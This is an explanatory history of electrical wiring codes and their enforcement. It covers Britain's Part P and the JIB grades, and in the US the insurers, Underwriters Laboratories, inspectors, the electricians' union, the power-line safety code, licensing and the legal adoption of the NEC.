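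In 1968 employers and the electricians' union set up the Joint Industry Board, which agrees pay and working conditions for electrical contracting in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and grades workers by competence. Its main skilled grades, from lowest to highest paid, are electrician, approved electrician and technician. An approved electrician must be able to work without detailed supervision and must know the wiring rules thoroughly, so learning the code can help an electrician earn more. However, the grades cover only firms that have accepted the agreement, and a one-person business rewiring kitchens usually has not.

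### Part P and the price of staying off the register

Part P of the Building Regulations brought household wiring in England and Wales under building law on 1 January 2005. It requires people who design and install this wiring to make "reasonable provision" to protect those who use, maintain or alter it from fire and injury. The official guidance calls for the work to meet BS 7671 or an equivalent standard, and a court may treat following the guidance as a sign of compliance. Scotland's building standards had already accepted the IEE's rules in this way.

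Anyone may still do electrical work at home, according to the Planning Portal, an official information site. But under Part P, anyone doing riskier jobs, such as installing a new circuit, had to notify the local building inspectors, known as building control, or belong to an approved scheme whose members certify their own work. The Department for Communities and Local Government's assessment of costs and benefits, *Building Regulations Part P, Electrical Safety in Dwellings* (2012), put the average cost of going through building control at £251 a job, including the time spent on the form. Scheme membership cost £381 a year plus £3.50 a job. Building control was cheaper for one job a year, but two jobs cost £502 through building control and £388 through a scheme. Anyone who did this work regularly therefore had a financial reason to join a scheme, which assessed the firm and checked its work.

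Before 2005 about 13,000 firms belonged to the NICEIC scheme or the contractors' association, and by 2012 nearly 40,000 had registered. The department estimated that registered firms did 95 per cent of contractors' notifiable work. It also acknowledged anecdotal evidence that people often failed to notify small jobs, which inspectors had little chance of discovering.

### Whether homes became safer

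More firms submitted to checks, but the effect on accidents is much harder to establish. The department used death records for its main comparison. A consultant engineer writing under the pseudonym MAPJ1 (2012) used fire statistics in *Analysis of domestic fires of electrical origin in UK* to argue that Part P had failed. The table also shows the spread of residual current devices, the British counterpart of the American ground-fault interrupter.

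| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from electric shock at home, England and Wales | 13.6 a year (2001–05) | 8.2 a year (2006–10) |
| Accidental home fires from wiring, plugs and leads, Great Britain | 2,800 (2004/05) | 3,200 (2008/09); 4,000 (2010/11) |
| Homes with a residual current device | 40% (2001) | 62% (2009) |

Deaths from shock at home fell by two-fifths, while deaths from shock elsewhere did not change. That suggests a cause specific to homes, such as Part P or the spread of residual current devices. The department's consultants assumed that half the fall was due to Part P, which gave an estimate of about 2.5 lives saved a year in England. A statistical analysis of the longer record could not separate the two effects. The before-and-after comparison of deaths also counts 2005, the first year of Part P, as "before".

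Older figures make the estimate look high. In an answer recorded in Hansard, the minister put electrical deaths at 307 in the five years to March 1981 and attributed only eight, fewer than two a year, to defective fixed wiring in buildings. Part P could save more lives than that only by preventing other kinds of accident. The department thought it did, partly by discouraging people from doing their own electrical work. Among deaths from wiring and appliances in the early 1990s where the victim's activity was known, about a third happened during such work.

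The financial case was also close. Over ten years the Department for Communities and Local Government valued the health benefits of Part P at £353 million and its costs at £350 million. More than half of the first year's estimated benefit came from an assumed fall in non-fatal shocks, of 30 per cent for fixed wiring and 15 per cent for portable appliances. Avoided fire damage and other savings raised the ten-year surplus to about £75 million. The department argued that the benefits would grow as electricians reworked more homes. It pointed out that deaths from carbon monoxide had not clearly fallen five years after the government began regulating gas fitters, but had after ten. That is a fair reason for patience, but not evidence that Part P was working.

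The fire figures offer the government less support. In 2004 it forecast 1,536 fewer fire-damaged homes a year in England and Wales. MAPJ1 fitted one trend line to electrical fires from 1993 to 2005 and another to those from 1993 to 2011. Electrical fires fell by about 100 a year before Part P, but by only about 60 a year over the whole period. Cooking fires, which Part P could not affect, fell faster over the same period. MAPJ1 concluded that the law had made matters slightly worse, and suggested that the expense of legal electrical work encouraged people to put off repairs and rely on extension leads.

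The forecast fall did not happen, but the evidence that Part P caused extra fires is weak. Fire services changed how they recorded incidents in April 2009, and the count of wiring fires jumped soon afterwards. E&T's *Electrical wiring fires increase across UK* reports 3,953 wiring fires in the UK in 2021, about the same as the 4,000 in Great Britain in 2010/11. Most of the increase since 2005 therefore seems to have come around the time of the recording change. MAPJ1's figures also include Scotland, where Part P does not apply. Comparing Scotland with England and Wales would have been a better test of Part P's effect.

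### The electrician at the door

The House of Commons Communities and Local Government Committee agreed in *Building Regulations certification of domestic electrical work* (2014) that Part P had raised standards, but it criticised how the scheme worked. Only 14 per cent of the public had heard of Part P, against 45 per cent for the equivalent gas register, and local councils enforced it unevenly. The committee was most concerned that the person who came to the house did not have to be a qualified electrician, as long as the registered firm had a qualified supervisor to check the work. It wanted everyone doing notifiable work to hold a full trade qualification.

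The government refused. In the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Government response to the CLG Select Committee's report* (2014), it replied that firms reasonably employed trainees under supervision, and that the supervisor was usually the electrician who came to the house, because over 70 per cent of registered firms had only one or two people. It also rejected a compulsory register as costly and unproven. In April 2013 it had already removed most small kitchen and outdoor jobs from the notification requirement in England, which it expected to cut notifiable jobs by 38 per cent. Electrical Safety First, a charity, notes that Wales did not make the same change. The exempted work still had to be safe, but nobody outside the job would routinely be told about it.

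Regulations made in 2020, however, require private landlords in England to keep their wiring to the standard in the eighteenth edition of the wiring rules and to have a qualified person inspect it at least every five years. A landlord who does not comply can be fined tens of thousands of pounds.

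## How insurers, a testing laboratory and inspectors enforced the code

The 1896 conference could only recommend its code, but the insurers who published it could make people follow it. Owners who wanted fire insurance had to accept the insurer's terms, which covered wiring from the earliest days of electric light. The standard in the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, dated 19 October 1881, called for wires with 50 per cent more conductivity than the lights needed, two coats of insulation and non-conducting fastenings.

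Thomas Edison had to satisfy the New York Board of Fire Underwriters. In May 1883 he asked for a copy of the form the board wrote when it passed a lighting company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*). When the board wrote to him that August about premises in Goerck Street, Manhattan, he replied two days later, "I am having done what you request", and promised to call within a week or so to arrange an inspection. In 1887 Edison learned from *Letter from Electric Club (New York), Charles Wilson Price* that he had been appointed to a committee that would consult the underwriters and then draft installation rules, so that electric light plants could get insurance.

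### Rules, visits and premiums

The Factory Mutuals, a group of twenty companies that insured mills, used a typical method. They advised mill managers to put a clause in every electrical contract requiring the work to follow the code and the fittings to come from the insurers' approved list. As in Britain, a wireman who ignored the code would then be in breach of contract. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*, with a preface dated August 1897, reprints the NEC with notes explaining the reasons for many of the rules, and opens with a short summary for busy mill managers.

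The insurers' inspectors then examined the work. The rulebook's extra notes on wiring cover points that the inspectors had found wiremen often misunderstood. An owner with unusual conditions could ask for special consideration, and the insurers promised to approve unlisted fittings freely if they were reliable.

A building that failed inspection could lose its insurance or cost more to insure. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) explains that insurers set premiums from schedules that took account of each hazard in a building, and that an owner with bad wiring could lose the best rate. This gave owners a financial reason to repair wiring even if they didn't understand electricity. If, to use invented figures, an insurer added 10 cents per $100 of cover for bad wiring, the owner of a mill insured for $200,000 would pay an extra $200 a year, and $500 of repairs would pay for themselves in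 two and a half years.

The insurers' own staff did not always understand the code either. In 1896, a year before the merged code, the Chicago engineers Pierce and Richardson wrote a guide for them called *The National Electrical Code*, a name the insurers' rules already used. The guide explained volts and amperes by comparing current to water in a pipe, because insurance agents feared electrical hazards but often could not recognise them. According to the publisher, the agents looked to the code for guidance "without knowing why or wherefore". An inspector in that position could only apply the rules literally, as the St. Louis inspectors had done in the breweries.

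### Why fire came before shock

Pierce and Richardson wrote "purely from the insurance man's point of view". Fire policies did not pay for an electrician's death in a mill if there was no fire.

The Factory Mutuals wanted outdoor wires kept clear of ladders and hose streams. They wanted indoor transformers placed where nobody would mistake the smoke of a burnt-out coil for a fire and soak the stock with water. Kennelly had proposed in 1896 that the low-voltage side of a transformer be connected to the ground to prevent deadly shocks, but the Factory Mutuals said only that this might "in some cases" be especially necessary for safety to life and from fire.

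Their note on generators is similar. The code required the machine's metal frame to be insulated from the ground, and according to the note, the danger was a short circuit if a second fault occurred elsewhere. The note does not mention the danger to a worker who touched the frame. The code's small print did protect workers in one case. If a high-voltage machine was too heavy to insulate, it needed an insulated platform around it, arranged so that nobody could touch the machine without standing on the platform.

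The insurers paid some attention to shock, but they had little reason to send anyone to check on people who worked on live lines. In 1916 the newsletter of Underwriters Laboratories, the testing laboratory that grew out of the insurers' work, reported the deaths of a labourer who struck 5,000-volt wires with an iron bar and a lineman who touched wires near the ones he was working on. An insurer's inspector who visited only insured buildings would not have come across either man.

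### Merrill and the World's Fair

William Merrill, the National Board's delegate in 1896, had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then inspected wiring for Boston's fire underwriters. He urged the underwriters to set up a system for testing equipment before it went on sale, but they refused.

Merrill got another chance at the World's Fair in Chicago. Its Palace of Electricity had a lot of new wiring close to flimsy walls of jute and plaster. In 1892 the fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories. Daniel Burnham, who was in charge of building the fair, strengthened the fire brigade and the water supply and adopted stricter inspections than he had planned. Chicago's insurers brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring, the exhibits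 and the fire alarms, and then wrote the policies.

IEEE gives Merrill most of the credit and reports that he had the necessary wiring changes made. Underwriters Laboratories, which has more reason to praise him, says only that his inspections were one reason the insurers went ahead. Burnham's precautions must have helped too. Either way, the insurers' threat to refuse cover was enough to make the fair safer. There were still electrical fires, though few. The worst fire of the season killed twelve firemen at a cold-storage building, and investigators found that the building's smokestack was badly designed.

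Merrill stayed in Chicago and founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. He rented a room above the stables of a fire patrol station and equipped it for about $350. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* dates the first test to 24 March 1894. Merrill found that an asbestos paper sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation was fireproof but did not insulate. In 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

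That first result also shows a limit of fire testing. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did slow fires, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters began contributing money, and in 1901 the bureau became a company, Underwriters Laboratories. Its charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers.

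### Testing what an inspector cannot see

Merrill warned in 1896 that a man who stocked wire could not tell whether its rubber met the rules. Brearley, whose book Underwriters Laboratories copyrighted, makes the same point about inspectors, who could say that a circuit needed a fuse but not whether a particular fuse would work. The average inspector lacked the time, laboratory and training to run tests.

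A manufacturer who wanted a product listed applied with a description of it, and the laboratory replied with the number and sizes of samples it needed. The tests took from ten days to six months, and the average in 1916 was a month. For electrical products, the engineers tried to answer five questions:

| Question | Example from Brearley |
|---|---|
| Does it suit its purpose? | A switch may be suitable for lamps but not for a motor |
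| Is it strong enough? | The metal armour of a common cable must not open under a 150-pound pull lasting one minute |
| Is the insulation good enough? | Engineers put far more than the normal voltage on a water heater to see whether its frame could become live |
| Does it overheat? | In 1918 the laboratory worked out how thick certain small parts of a fuse's base had to be |
| Can it produce an unwanted arc? | An arc near explosive vapour or dust could cause an explosion |

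The water heater test shows that by 1923 the laboratory was checking for shock as well as fire. It also had a casualty department, which dealt with accidents. Casualty insurance had become a large business, and insurers who paid for injuries had a reason to prevent them.

The engineers' report went to the Electrical Council, a group of 48 outside experts, many of them insurance men. If the council was satisfied, the laboratory could list the product.

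A passing sample did not prove that the factory would keep making the product to the same standard. Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, raised this concern in 1896 when he objected to the insurers' list of approved wire. The laboratory introduced its label service in 1906 to address this problem. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, the fire helped inspire the service, apparently because Merrill saw how easily worthless fire-protection products could be sold.

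Before a factory received any labels, an engineer checked that it could make the product in quantity. The laboratory then wrote a handbook of the examinations and tests for that product, and gave the manufacturer a copy so that the inspector could not make up requirements. The factory got its labels after an inspector had examined every item in the first batch. Inspectors kept visiting, sometimes without warning, for as long as the factory used the labels. The manufacturer could not change the product, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting the laboratory.

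One manufacturer with twelve plants under the service thought these visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants were not using his test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Correcting these problems took three years. Brearley tells this story to advertise the service, but it also shows why a written specification was not enough.

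The label could also affect the price. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, the auctioneer told electrical dealers that a case of sockets was approved, and it sold at $10 a hundred. The buyer found that the sockets were not on the laboratory's list, and when the auctioneer put them up again, the best bid was $4. Annoyance at the auctioneer may explain some of the drop. But these were mostly low-end dealers who did not particularly care about quality, and they knew that contractors wanted listed goods because inspectors looked for the label. Manufacturers used about 50 million labels in 1915 and about 50 million a month by 1922. The label certified only that a product met a minimum standard.

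### Who paid the laboratory

In 1917 Underwriters Laboratories separated financially from the National Board and relied on fees from manufacturers, which gave it a reason to pass their products.

Insurers' money had also caused trouble. Disputes over wire, hose and acetylene equipment had led to lawsuits, and C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wanted to keep the board out of them. Merrill objected to the board's press notices because they gave the impression that the board made large yearly contributions to the laboratory, and he wanted the laboratory to be visibly independent of the insurers.

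The laboratory's main reply to the charge of bias was that manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed. Its engineers also refused favours. When a grateful manufacturer gave four of them watches worth a thousand dollars each, they handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back after a heated hour-long meeting in his office.

The fee argument is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer paid for the test if its product failed but could go on paying for factory inspections for years if it passed. The laboratory was also less detached from its clients than its 2016 history suggests. The history reports that the engineers took pride in not acting as consultants for failed products, but Brearley boasts that their early criticism helped hundreds of products to succeed, and the manufacturer with the watches had passed after making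 changes that the four engineers suggested. Both accounts come from the laboratory's side, so they probably include little about lenient decisions.

The insurers' continuing involvement was a stronger reason for the laboratory to keep its tests strict. Insurers used its ratings to decide what to insure, so a lax label would have cost them money. They sat on the councils that reviewed the engineers' findings, and a manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired the laboratory's board from 1921 to 1938. Manufacturers with good products also had a reason to want strict tests, since a label that anyone could get would not have raised the price of a socket.

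According to a late-1990s company profile, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, client fees still supported the laboratory, a non-profit organisation with sales of $351.5 million in 1997.

### From insurance staff to city inspectors

Earley notes that most of the first inspectors worked for insurers and few worked for governments. Cities later wrote the code into their ordinances and hired inspectors to enforce it. By 1923 a contractor could expect visits from both a city inspector and an insurance inspector.

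Having more inspectors did not bring more agreement. The inspectors founded a national body, the International Association of Electrical Inspectors (IAEI), in November 1928, and IAEI Magazine first appeared in March 1929. In January 1930 the association's bulletin printed an article titled "What the Industry Thinks of Inspectors" (listed in Brainfiller's *IAEI News January 1930 Vol II No 1*). According to the article, the industry hardly thought about inspectors at all, and otherwise saw them as "an unorganized police force" that contributed to safety but promoted disorder.

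The article, which IAEI Magazine has since reprinted, uses the example of the safety switch, an iron box containing a switch and a fuse. One place required the cover to have hinges on the left, another on the right and a third on top, while a fourth banned hinges and required screws. A wholesaler had to stock six versions of one size to satisfy the cities in his territory. The author estimated that inspectors saved the public millions of dollars in fire losses but also wasted millions through such differences. He gave no calculation, but it is hard to see how all four hinge rules could have been necessary for safety.

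The proposed remedies included a national association, a uniform ordinance for every city and a rule that the broader of two applicable requirements should govern. The call for a national association is odd in the bulletin of an association already a year old, so the author may have written the text earlier. He also made a riskier proposal, that inspectors should become a branch of the electrical industry instead of an offshoot of the insurance business or a city department, and should encourage contractors to sell customers more adequate wiring. He thought the public would trust inspectors because they were neutral, but an inspector who helps to sell wiring is less neutral about it.

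On 1 January 2024, the International Association of Electrical Inspectors (IAEI) became the Independent Alliance of the Electrical Industry, keeping its initials, according to its announcement.

### No approval, no current

As in Britain, refusing to connect a building to the electricity supply was a stronger sanction than raising its insurance premium. An owner could go without insurance or look for a less demanding insurer, but could not use new wiring without electricity.

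American electricity companies sometimes used this power to require the insurers' approval as well as the city's. In a New York case described by Justice Scott, the city's Department of Water Supply, Gas and Electricity had approved a customer's equipment, but the company refused to supply current because the customer had no certificate from the New York Board of Fire Underwriters. The trial judge treated the city's approval as enough, directing a verdict for the customer and not letting the jury consider the company's demand for the certificate.

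Today, enforcement usually relies on public inspectors. Mississippi Power's *Inspections*, a page of the utility's service rules, requires customers' wiring to meet the NEC and any state, county or city inspection requirements. Where inspection is required, the company will not connect the wiring until an authorised inspector has approved it and released it for connection, so an electrician who skips the inspection leaves the customer without power.

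The company itself does not inspect the wiring. It can refuse or cut off supply if it sees something it considers hazardous, but it does not promise to look. The check therefore works best on new buildings, because a homeowner who adds a circuit years later already has a supply, and the company may never learn of the work.

In places with no public inspector, Mississippi Power may ask the electrician or the customer for written notice that the installation is ready for service, so the person vouching for the wiring may be the one who installed it.

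## What electricians' unions contributed

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union in North America, had no delegate at the 1896 conference that led to the National Electrical Code. It later helped write rules, but its influence came mostly through training electricians. Training mattered because, where nobody inspects a job, a code works only if the electrician knows it and follows it.

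### A union for linemen and wiremen

In 1890 electrical workers from all over the country came to St. Louis to wire an exhibition, and after work they compared conditions. According to IBEW's *History & Structure*, $2.50 a day was good pay for a wireman, while plumbers in large cities averaged $3.37 and bricklayers $3.88. Linemen commonly worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and employers offered no training. In November 1891 ten delegates representing 286 members met in St. Louis and founded a national union.

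The union's stated goals included adequate pay, shorter hours and "reasonable methods of work". Safety was not listed, although shorter hours probably made line work less dangerous.

The union's first president, a lineman named Henry Miller, travelled from city to city with his tools, taking jobs and organising local unions. On 10 July 1896, less than four months after the code conference, he was repairing storm damage for the Potomac Electric Power Company in Washington when he received a shock, fell from the pole and struck his head. He died about eight hours later, and the company paid for his burial. The 1897 code was written mainly for buildings and would have done little to protect him.

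### How many linemen died

According to the union's history, one lineman died for every two hired in some areas, and the national death rate for electrical workers was twice the average for other industries. Dean (2021), the head of a union local, repeats both claims in *When It Comes to Safety, We Owe It to Each Other*. *The Evolution of the Lineman*, by Lowell Corporation, which makes linemen's tools, puts linemen's deaths at about one in three between the 1890s and the 1930s. Electricity Today's *How Dangerous Is Linemen Work* puts them at nearly one in four.

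None of them cites a source or gives the period over which the deaths occurred. If half of all linemen died over twenty-year careers, about 3.4 per cent died each year, but if half died within five years, about 13 per cent did.

Reliable accident figures probably did not exist. The Bureau of Standards, then drafting the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC) for power stations and lines, complained in 1915 that most states and companies handled accident reports inadequately. For its *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918), the Bureau collected a hundred typical electrical accidents, mainly from 1913 newspapers. Half of them involved electrical workers, but the Bureau warned that this did not show how accidents were divided between workers and the public.

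The one-in-two claim shows that linemen remembered the work as exceptionally deadly, but it is weak evidence of how many died. The union's accounts would be better evidence, because from 1892 the union paid a $50 funeral benefit for each member who died. Its history does not calculate a death rate from those payments.

### Three years under a journeyman

The union's first constitution required an apprentice to train for at least three years under a journeyman, a fully trained worker, before joining. It also limited the number of apprentices for each journeyman. The union later lengthened the apprenticeship and made applicants pass an examination.

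The limit on apprentice numbers had a practical purpose, since one journeyman cannot watch six apprentices at once near live wires. It also kept down the number of people entering the trade, which helped members' wages.

At first the union could not enforce these rules. Its officers earned their living at the trade and had little time for union business, and its own history says that many unskilled and incompetent workers joined. The same history credits the apprenticeship with improving electrical workers' safety record in the 1890s, but it gives no figures. The apprenticeship is unlikely to have made much difference so soon, because many members had not served one.

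The union became better organised after 1903, when it began paying its president a full-time salary. The new president, Frank McNulty, punished locals that broke the union's constitution, and employers came to expect that locals would keep to their contracts. These contracts brought the training rules to building sites, because a contractor who agreed to employ union members could not hire workers for those jobs who had not met the union's entry requirements.

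In 1920 the union and the electrical contractors' association set up the Council on Industrial Relations to settle disputes between them. Each side had the same number of members, the parties submitted disputes voluntarily, and every decision had to be unanimous. The council has since settled thousands of disputes without strikes. It kept the two sides cooperating, though it did not write safety rules. They later ran the national training system together.

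Many electrical workers did not belong to the union. It had 1,700 members in 1897, and the 1900 census counted 50,717 electricians. By the official figures, membership reached 148,072 in 1919, then fell by more than 60 per cent to 56,349 by 1925 as unemployment rose and employers campaigned against unions. Burton (1923), in *Electrical Workers Unite*, estimated that all the unions with electrical workers had organised no more than a tenth of the workers they could have, though Burton was attacking the union's leaders and had a reason to choose a low figure. Most electricians of the 1920s probably learned the code from employers, inspectors or the book itself.

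### Putting the code into the training

The link between apprenticeship and the code is clearest in national standards that the union and the contractors issued in 1941 and revised during the war. The revised version is the War Manpower Commission's *National Apprenticeship and Training Standards for the Electrical Industry* (1945). The committee responsible for it included six representatives of the contractors and six of the union.

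An apprentice signed an agreement with a local committee of contractors and union members, worked at least 8,000 hours and spent at least 144 hours a year in class. The standards required every craftsman to have a working knowledge of the municipal, state and national codes, and recognised a higher grade, the supervising electrician, who was qualified to interpret them. Learning the code could help a worker to advance, as in the British grading scheme of 1968.

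The committee wanted such thorough training because every job was different and journeymen had to make decisions on the spot. A journeyman who had to ask about every unusual wall or motor would have been little use to a contractor, and one who guessed could have left a fault that nobody found for years.

At 144 hours a year, classes came to 576 hours over four years, equal to about 7 per cent of the time spent at work. Apprentices therefore learned most of what they knew from the journeymen beside them, who could pass on bad habits as easily as good ones. Classes and periodic examinations gave apprentices another source to check those habits against.

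In 1947 the union and the contractors' association created a permanent training committee, now called the Electrical Training Alliance. By 2016 it had trained more than 350,000 apprentices through its local programmes. The basic pattern of combining work with classes extends well beyond the union's own programmes. According to a 2012 federal description of the trade, each year of training still included 2,000 hours of work and at least 144 hours of class, with the requirements of the electrical code among the subjects. The description also noted that qualified electricians may need further classes when the code changes.

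### The workers and the safety code for power lines

When the Bureau of Standards began work on the NESC in 1913, the union was recovering from a split. Between 1908 and 1912 a breakaway group had controlled perhaps three-quarters of organised electrical workers in the United States and Canada.

In August 1914, the Bureau of Standards published the rules for workers, *Safety Rules to Be Observed in the Operation and Maintenance*, before the rest of the code. The Bureau explained that working methods mattered so much because better construction could keep the public away from dangerous parts, but electrical workers had to go near them. A lineman's safety depended on whether someone had cut the current and whether the whole crew knew it.

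The Bureau of Standards drew much of its *Safety Rules to Be Observed in the Operation of Electrical Equipment* (1915) from company rulebooks, and also took suggestions from state commissions, company officials and workmen. It sent about 2,000 copies of a draft to electrical companies and received several hundred letters in reply. The Bureau's staff then made the final revision with the accident committee of the National Electric Light Association, the power companies' trade body.

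The rest of the draft appeared in April 1915. In the introduction to the Bureau of Standards' *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915), the Bureau's director acknowledged the help of "representatives" of the electrical workers, among others, without naming them. They almost certainly included people from the IBEW, since it is the only union among the 23 national organisations on the Bureau's 1918 list of cooperating bodies.

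The union was also due to send delegates to a conference in Washington in October 1915, where all the interested groups would discuss, amend and approve the code. Rosa (1916), in *The New York conference on the National Electrical Safety Code*, explains that the meeting did not take place as planned because the electrical engineers' institute and two associations of power companies urgently asked for a postponement. The Bureau instead met representatives of the utilities and some manufacturers in New York for two weeks. Rosa counted 85 people at the sessions.

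The New York meeting made important changes to some rules, according to the Bureau's second edition of November 1916. A two-day general conference for all interests followed in Chicago in May 1916. By then the companies' engineers had already reviewed the whole code in detail, so anyone who wanted a different rule had to argue against a text those engineers had largely accepted.

### What the rules gave linemen

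The Bureau's introductions do not record what the workers' representatives asked for, so it is hard to credit any particular rule to the union. The rules do show how far the code went in protecting workers. The Bureau used "shall" for requirements and "should" for strong recommendations. It often chose "should" when it thought a rule was fair for some companies but not all. This table compares the 1915 rules with the Bureau of Standards' *Safety Rules for the Operation of Electrical Equipment and Lines* (1926).

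| Subject | 1915 | 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers on live lines above 750 volts, at night or in wet weather | "Should", except in emergencies | "Should", except for trouble or emergency work; also covers work dangerously near such lines |
| Making sure workers are fit and qualified | Employer "should" take every reasonable step | Employer "shall" take every reasonable step |
| First aid and resuscitation | Regular drills required | Thorough instruction required |
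| Work that employees believe they cannot do safely | Employees "should not" undertake it | The corresponding rule leaves this out |

A union would most obviously have wanted to strengthen the rule about two workers. A second person can cut the current or begin artificial respiration, and the Bureau believed prompt resuscitation could have prevented many deaths. But the company has to pay a second wage, and after eleven years the rule was still only a recommendation.

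Other provisions did bind employers who accepted the code. These employers had to give workers a copy of the rules, make sure workers followed them, and supply protective equipment such as insulating gloves. In 1926, if a worker and the company disagreed about what a rule meant, the company's decision was final unless someone appealed to the regulator.

The main reason the Bureau gave for producing these rules was the spread of workers' compensation laws, not the union. These laws require employers to pay for injuries at work. State commissions urgently needed rules for preventing such injuries, and thousands of smaller power companies had no printed rules.

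### Seats on the committees today

Labour now has a formal role in writing both American codes. Seven technical subcommittees prepare revisions to the NESC, and a main committee votes on them. IEEE's *Join the NESC* lists electric and communications labour as a separate interest category, alongside manufacturers, government, and private and public utilities. No category may hold more than a third of the seats on a subcommittee.

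That limit prevents any one category from controlling a subcommittee, but it does not make labour equal to the employers. Private and public electricity companies count as two categories, and private and public communications companies as two more. On a subcommittee of 24, labour could have at most eight seats, while the four utility categories together could have well over half.

The union's first seat on the NEC's committees is harder to date. The code now has 18 panels, whose members include labour representatives, manufacturers, inspectors, users, installers and testing laboratories. According to *Codes & Standards*, the contractors' association Independent Electrical Contractors has a representative and an alternate on every panel, and in March 2026 its own committee spent two days reviewing more than 110 proposals for the 2029 edition. A panel that rejects a proposal must give its reason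 in writing. An individual electrician can suggest a change, but an organisation that can send people to every panel has a much better chance of getting one adopted.

### Licences and who benefits from them

Union training rules apply only where the union has members or contracts, while a licensing law covers everyone who does the work for pay. License applicants usually have to pass an exam on electrical theory, the NEC and local codes, so in most places electricians must know the code to work, whether or not they join a union.

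The joint apprenticeship committee of 1945 described the trade's work as a matter of public welfare. It said that electrical workers prevented fires and protected lives, and that city councils, legislatures and courts recognised this. On this view, an examination protects customers, who cannot judge hidden wiring, by keeping out people who would install it dangerously.

A licence also makes electricians scarcer. When construction is busy, workers from other industries can normally move into it, which holds wages down. *Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) cites research by Jeffrey Perloff, who found that state regulation made such moves much harder for electricians than for labourers or plumbers. People already in the trade gain from this at their customers' expense.

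Licensing has spread even as union membership has declined. Kleiner and Park count 38 states with state-level licensing in 1992 and 45 in 2007, including the District of Columbia. Between 2000 and 2007 the unionised share of electricians fell from 39.0 to 34.2 per cent. Four of the seven states that adopted state licensing in this period were Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Texas, which are not union strongholds. Unions may have campaigned for these laws, but union strength does not explain the recent spread of licensing. New York, Illinois and several other states left licensing to cities and counties, whose requirements are sometimes stricter.

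Kleiner and Park used survey data on about 9,700 electricians from 1992 to 2007 to estimate how licensing was related to pay. They adjusted for differences such as age, education and state.

| Characteristic | Difference in hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Local licensing | About 12% higher |
| Particular state entry requirements, such as an examination or a minimum age | About 6–8% higher |
| State licensing in itself | No consistent difference |
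| Union membership | About 31% higher |

The union figure is converted from the source's estimate, which is in logarithms. Union members may do different work from other electricians, so membership itself may not account for the whole difference.

Licensing could raise electricians' wages by restricting entry, so that there are fewer electricians, or by improving skill, so that they do better work. As the Cato Institute's *Analyzing Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* points out, both views predict higher wages, so wages alone do not settle which is right.

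Evidence on safety could help separate the two explanations. Kleiner and Park found that licensing had no systematic effect on electricians' rates of injury or death, or on how serious their injuries were. Deaths and injuries fell over the period, but federal safety rules introduced in the mid-1990s reduced work on live circuits, so licensing does not necessarily explain the fall.

Their result is a reason to doubt that licences protect electricians, but the study is not a strong test. Only seven states changed to state-level licensing during the study, two of them in its final year. The injury data also include power-line workers, whom a licence for wiring buildings usually does not cover, and contact with overhead lines caused 18 per cent of the deaths.

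More importantly, the study measured harm to electricians, while the main argument for licensing is that it protects their customers. A badly wired socket is more likely to hurt the family that uses it for twenty years than the electrician who installed it. Testing that argument would require comparing fires and shocks in homes before and after states changed their licensing laws, much as the British government tried to do with Part P.

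Making employers pay for injuries seems to have protected workers more than safety standards did. Kleiner and Park cite research by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, who found that workers' compensation laws reduced deaths at work by about a third, much more than the standards did.

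## How the codes became law and what the courts did with them

The NEC is legally binding only where a government has adopted it. American governments rarely write their own electrical rules. They pass a short law or regulation that makes the NEC, a book of some 900 pages, compulsory. Lawyers call this adoption by reference.

### From a private book to public law

To adopt the code, a town council first names a particular edition, such as the 2023 one. Naming "the latest edition" would save work later, but it would let a private association change the town's law without a council vote, and many American courts have refused to allow that.

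The council can then amend the text. The *NEC Adoption List*, a state-by-state table on electrical trainer Mike Holt's website, notes local amendments in ten states. *Risky Business Evolution and Adoption of the NEC*, an article in the contractors' magazine Electrical Contractor, says governments often change nothing because they trust the committees that wrote the code.

Next, the council decides who will enforce the rules. The code calls this person or department the "authority having jurisdiction". It is usually the chief electrical inspector, who interprets the rules and can permit exceptions, as insurers' inspectors could under the 1897 edition. The ordinance also sets a penalty, commonly a fine, which matters most for alterations because a new building that fails inspection normally gets no electricity.

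Finally, the council sets a start date. Buildings take months or years to design, so governments usually exempt projects already under way. When the Kentucky Department of Housing, Buildings and Construction began enforcing new requirements on 15 July 2026, it exempted any project that had an approved plan or an electrical permit from before that date.

Minnesota adopted the 2026 edition in less than a year. A state committee began reviewing it in September 2025, according to minutes from the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025). In October the department explained the form members could use to flag changes that worried them or needed a cost analysis, and invited public comment. The edition took effect on 17 August 2026.

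### Which edition is the law

The table compares two counts. The equipment maker Eaton published the first, which is credited to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). The second is based on the later adoption list.

| Edition in force | States, October 2025 | States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 10 |
| 2023 | 20 | 18 |
| 2020 | 19 | 14 |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 |
| 2008 | 2 | 1 |
| No statewide edition | 4 | 6 |

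The ten states on the 2026 edition include Washington, which moves to it on 31 December, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules* (2026). The two compilers seem to classify some states differently, which probably explains the apparent rise in states without a statewide edition. Indiana is listed under 2008 because its commercial buildings follow that edition, although its houses follow the 2017 edition.

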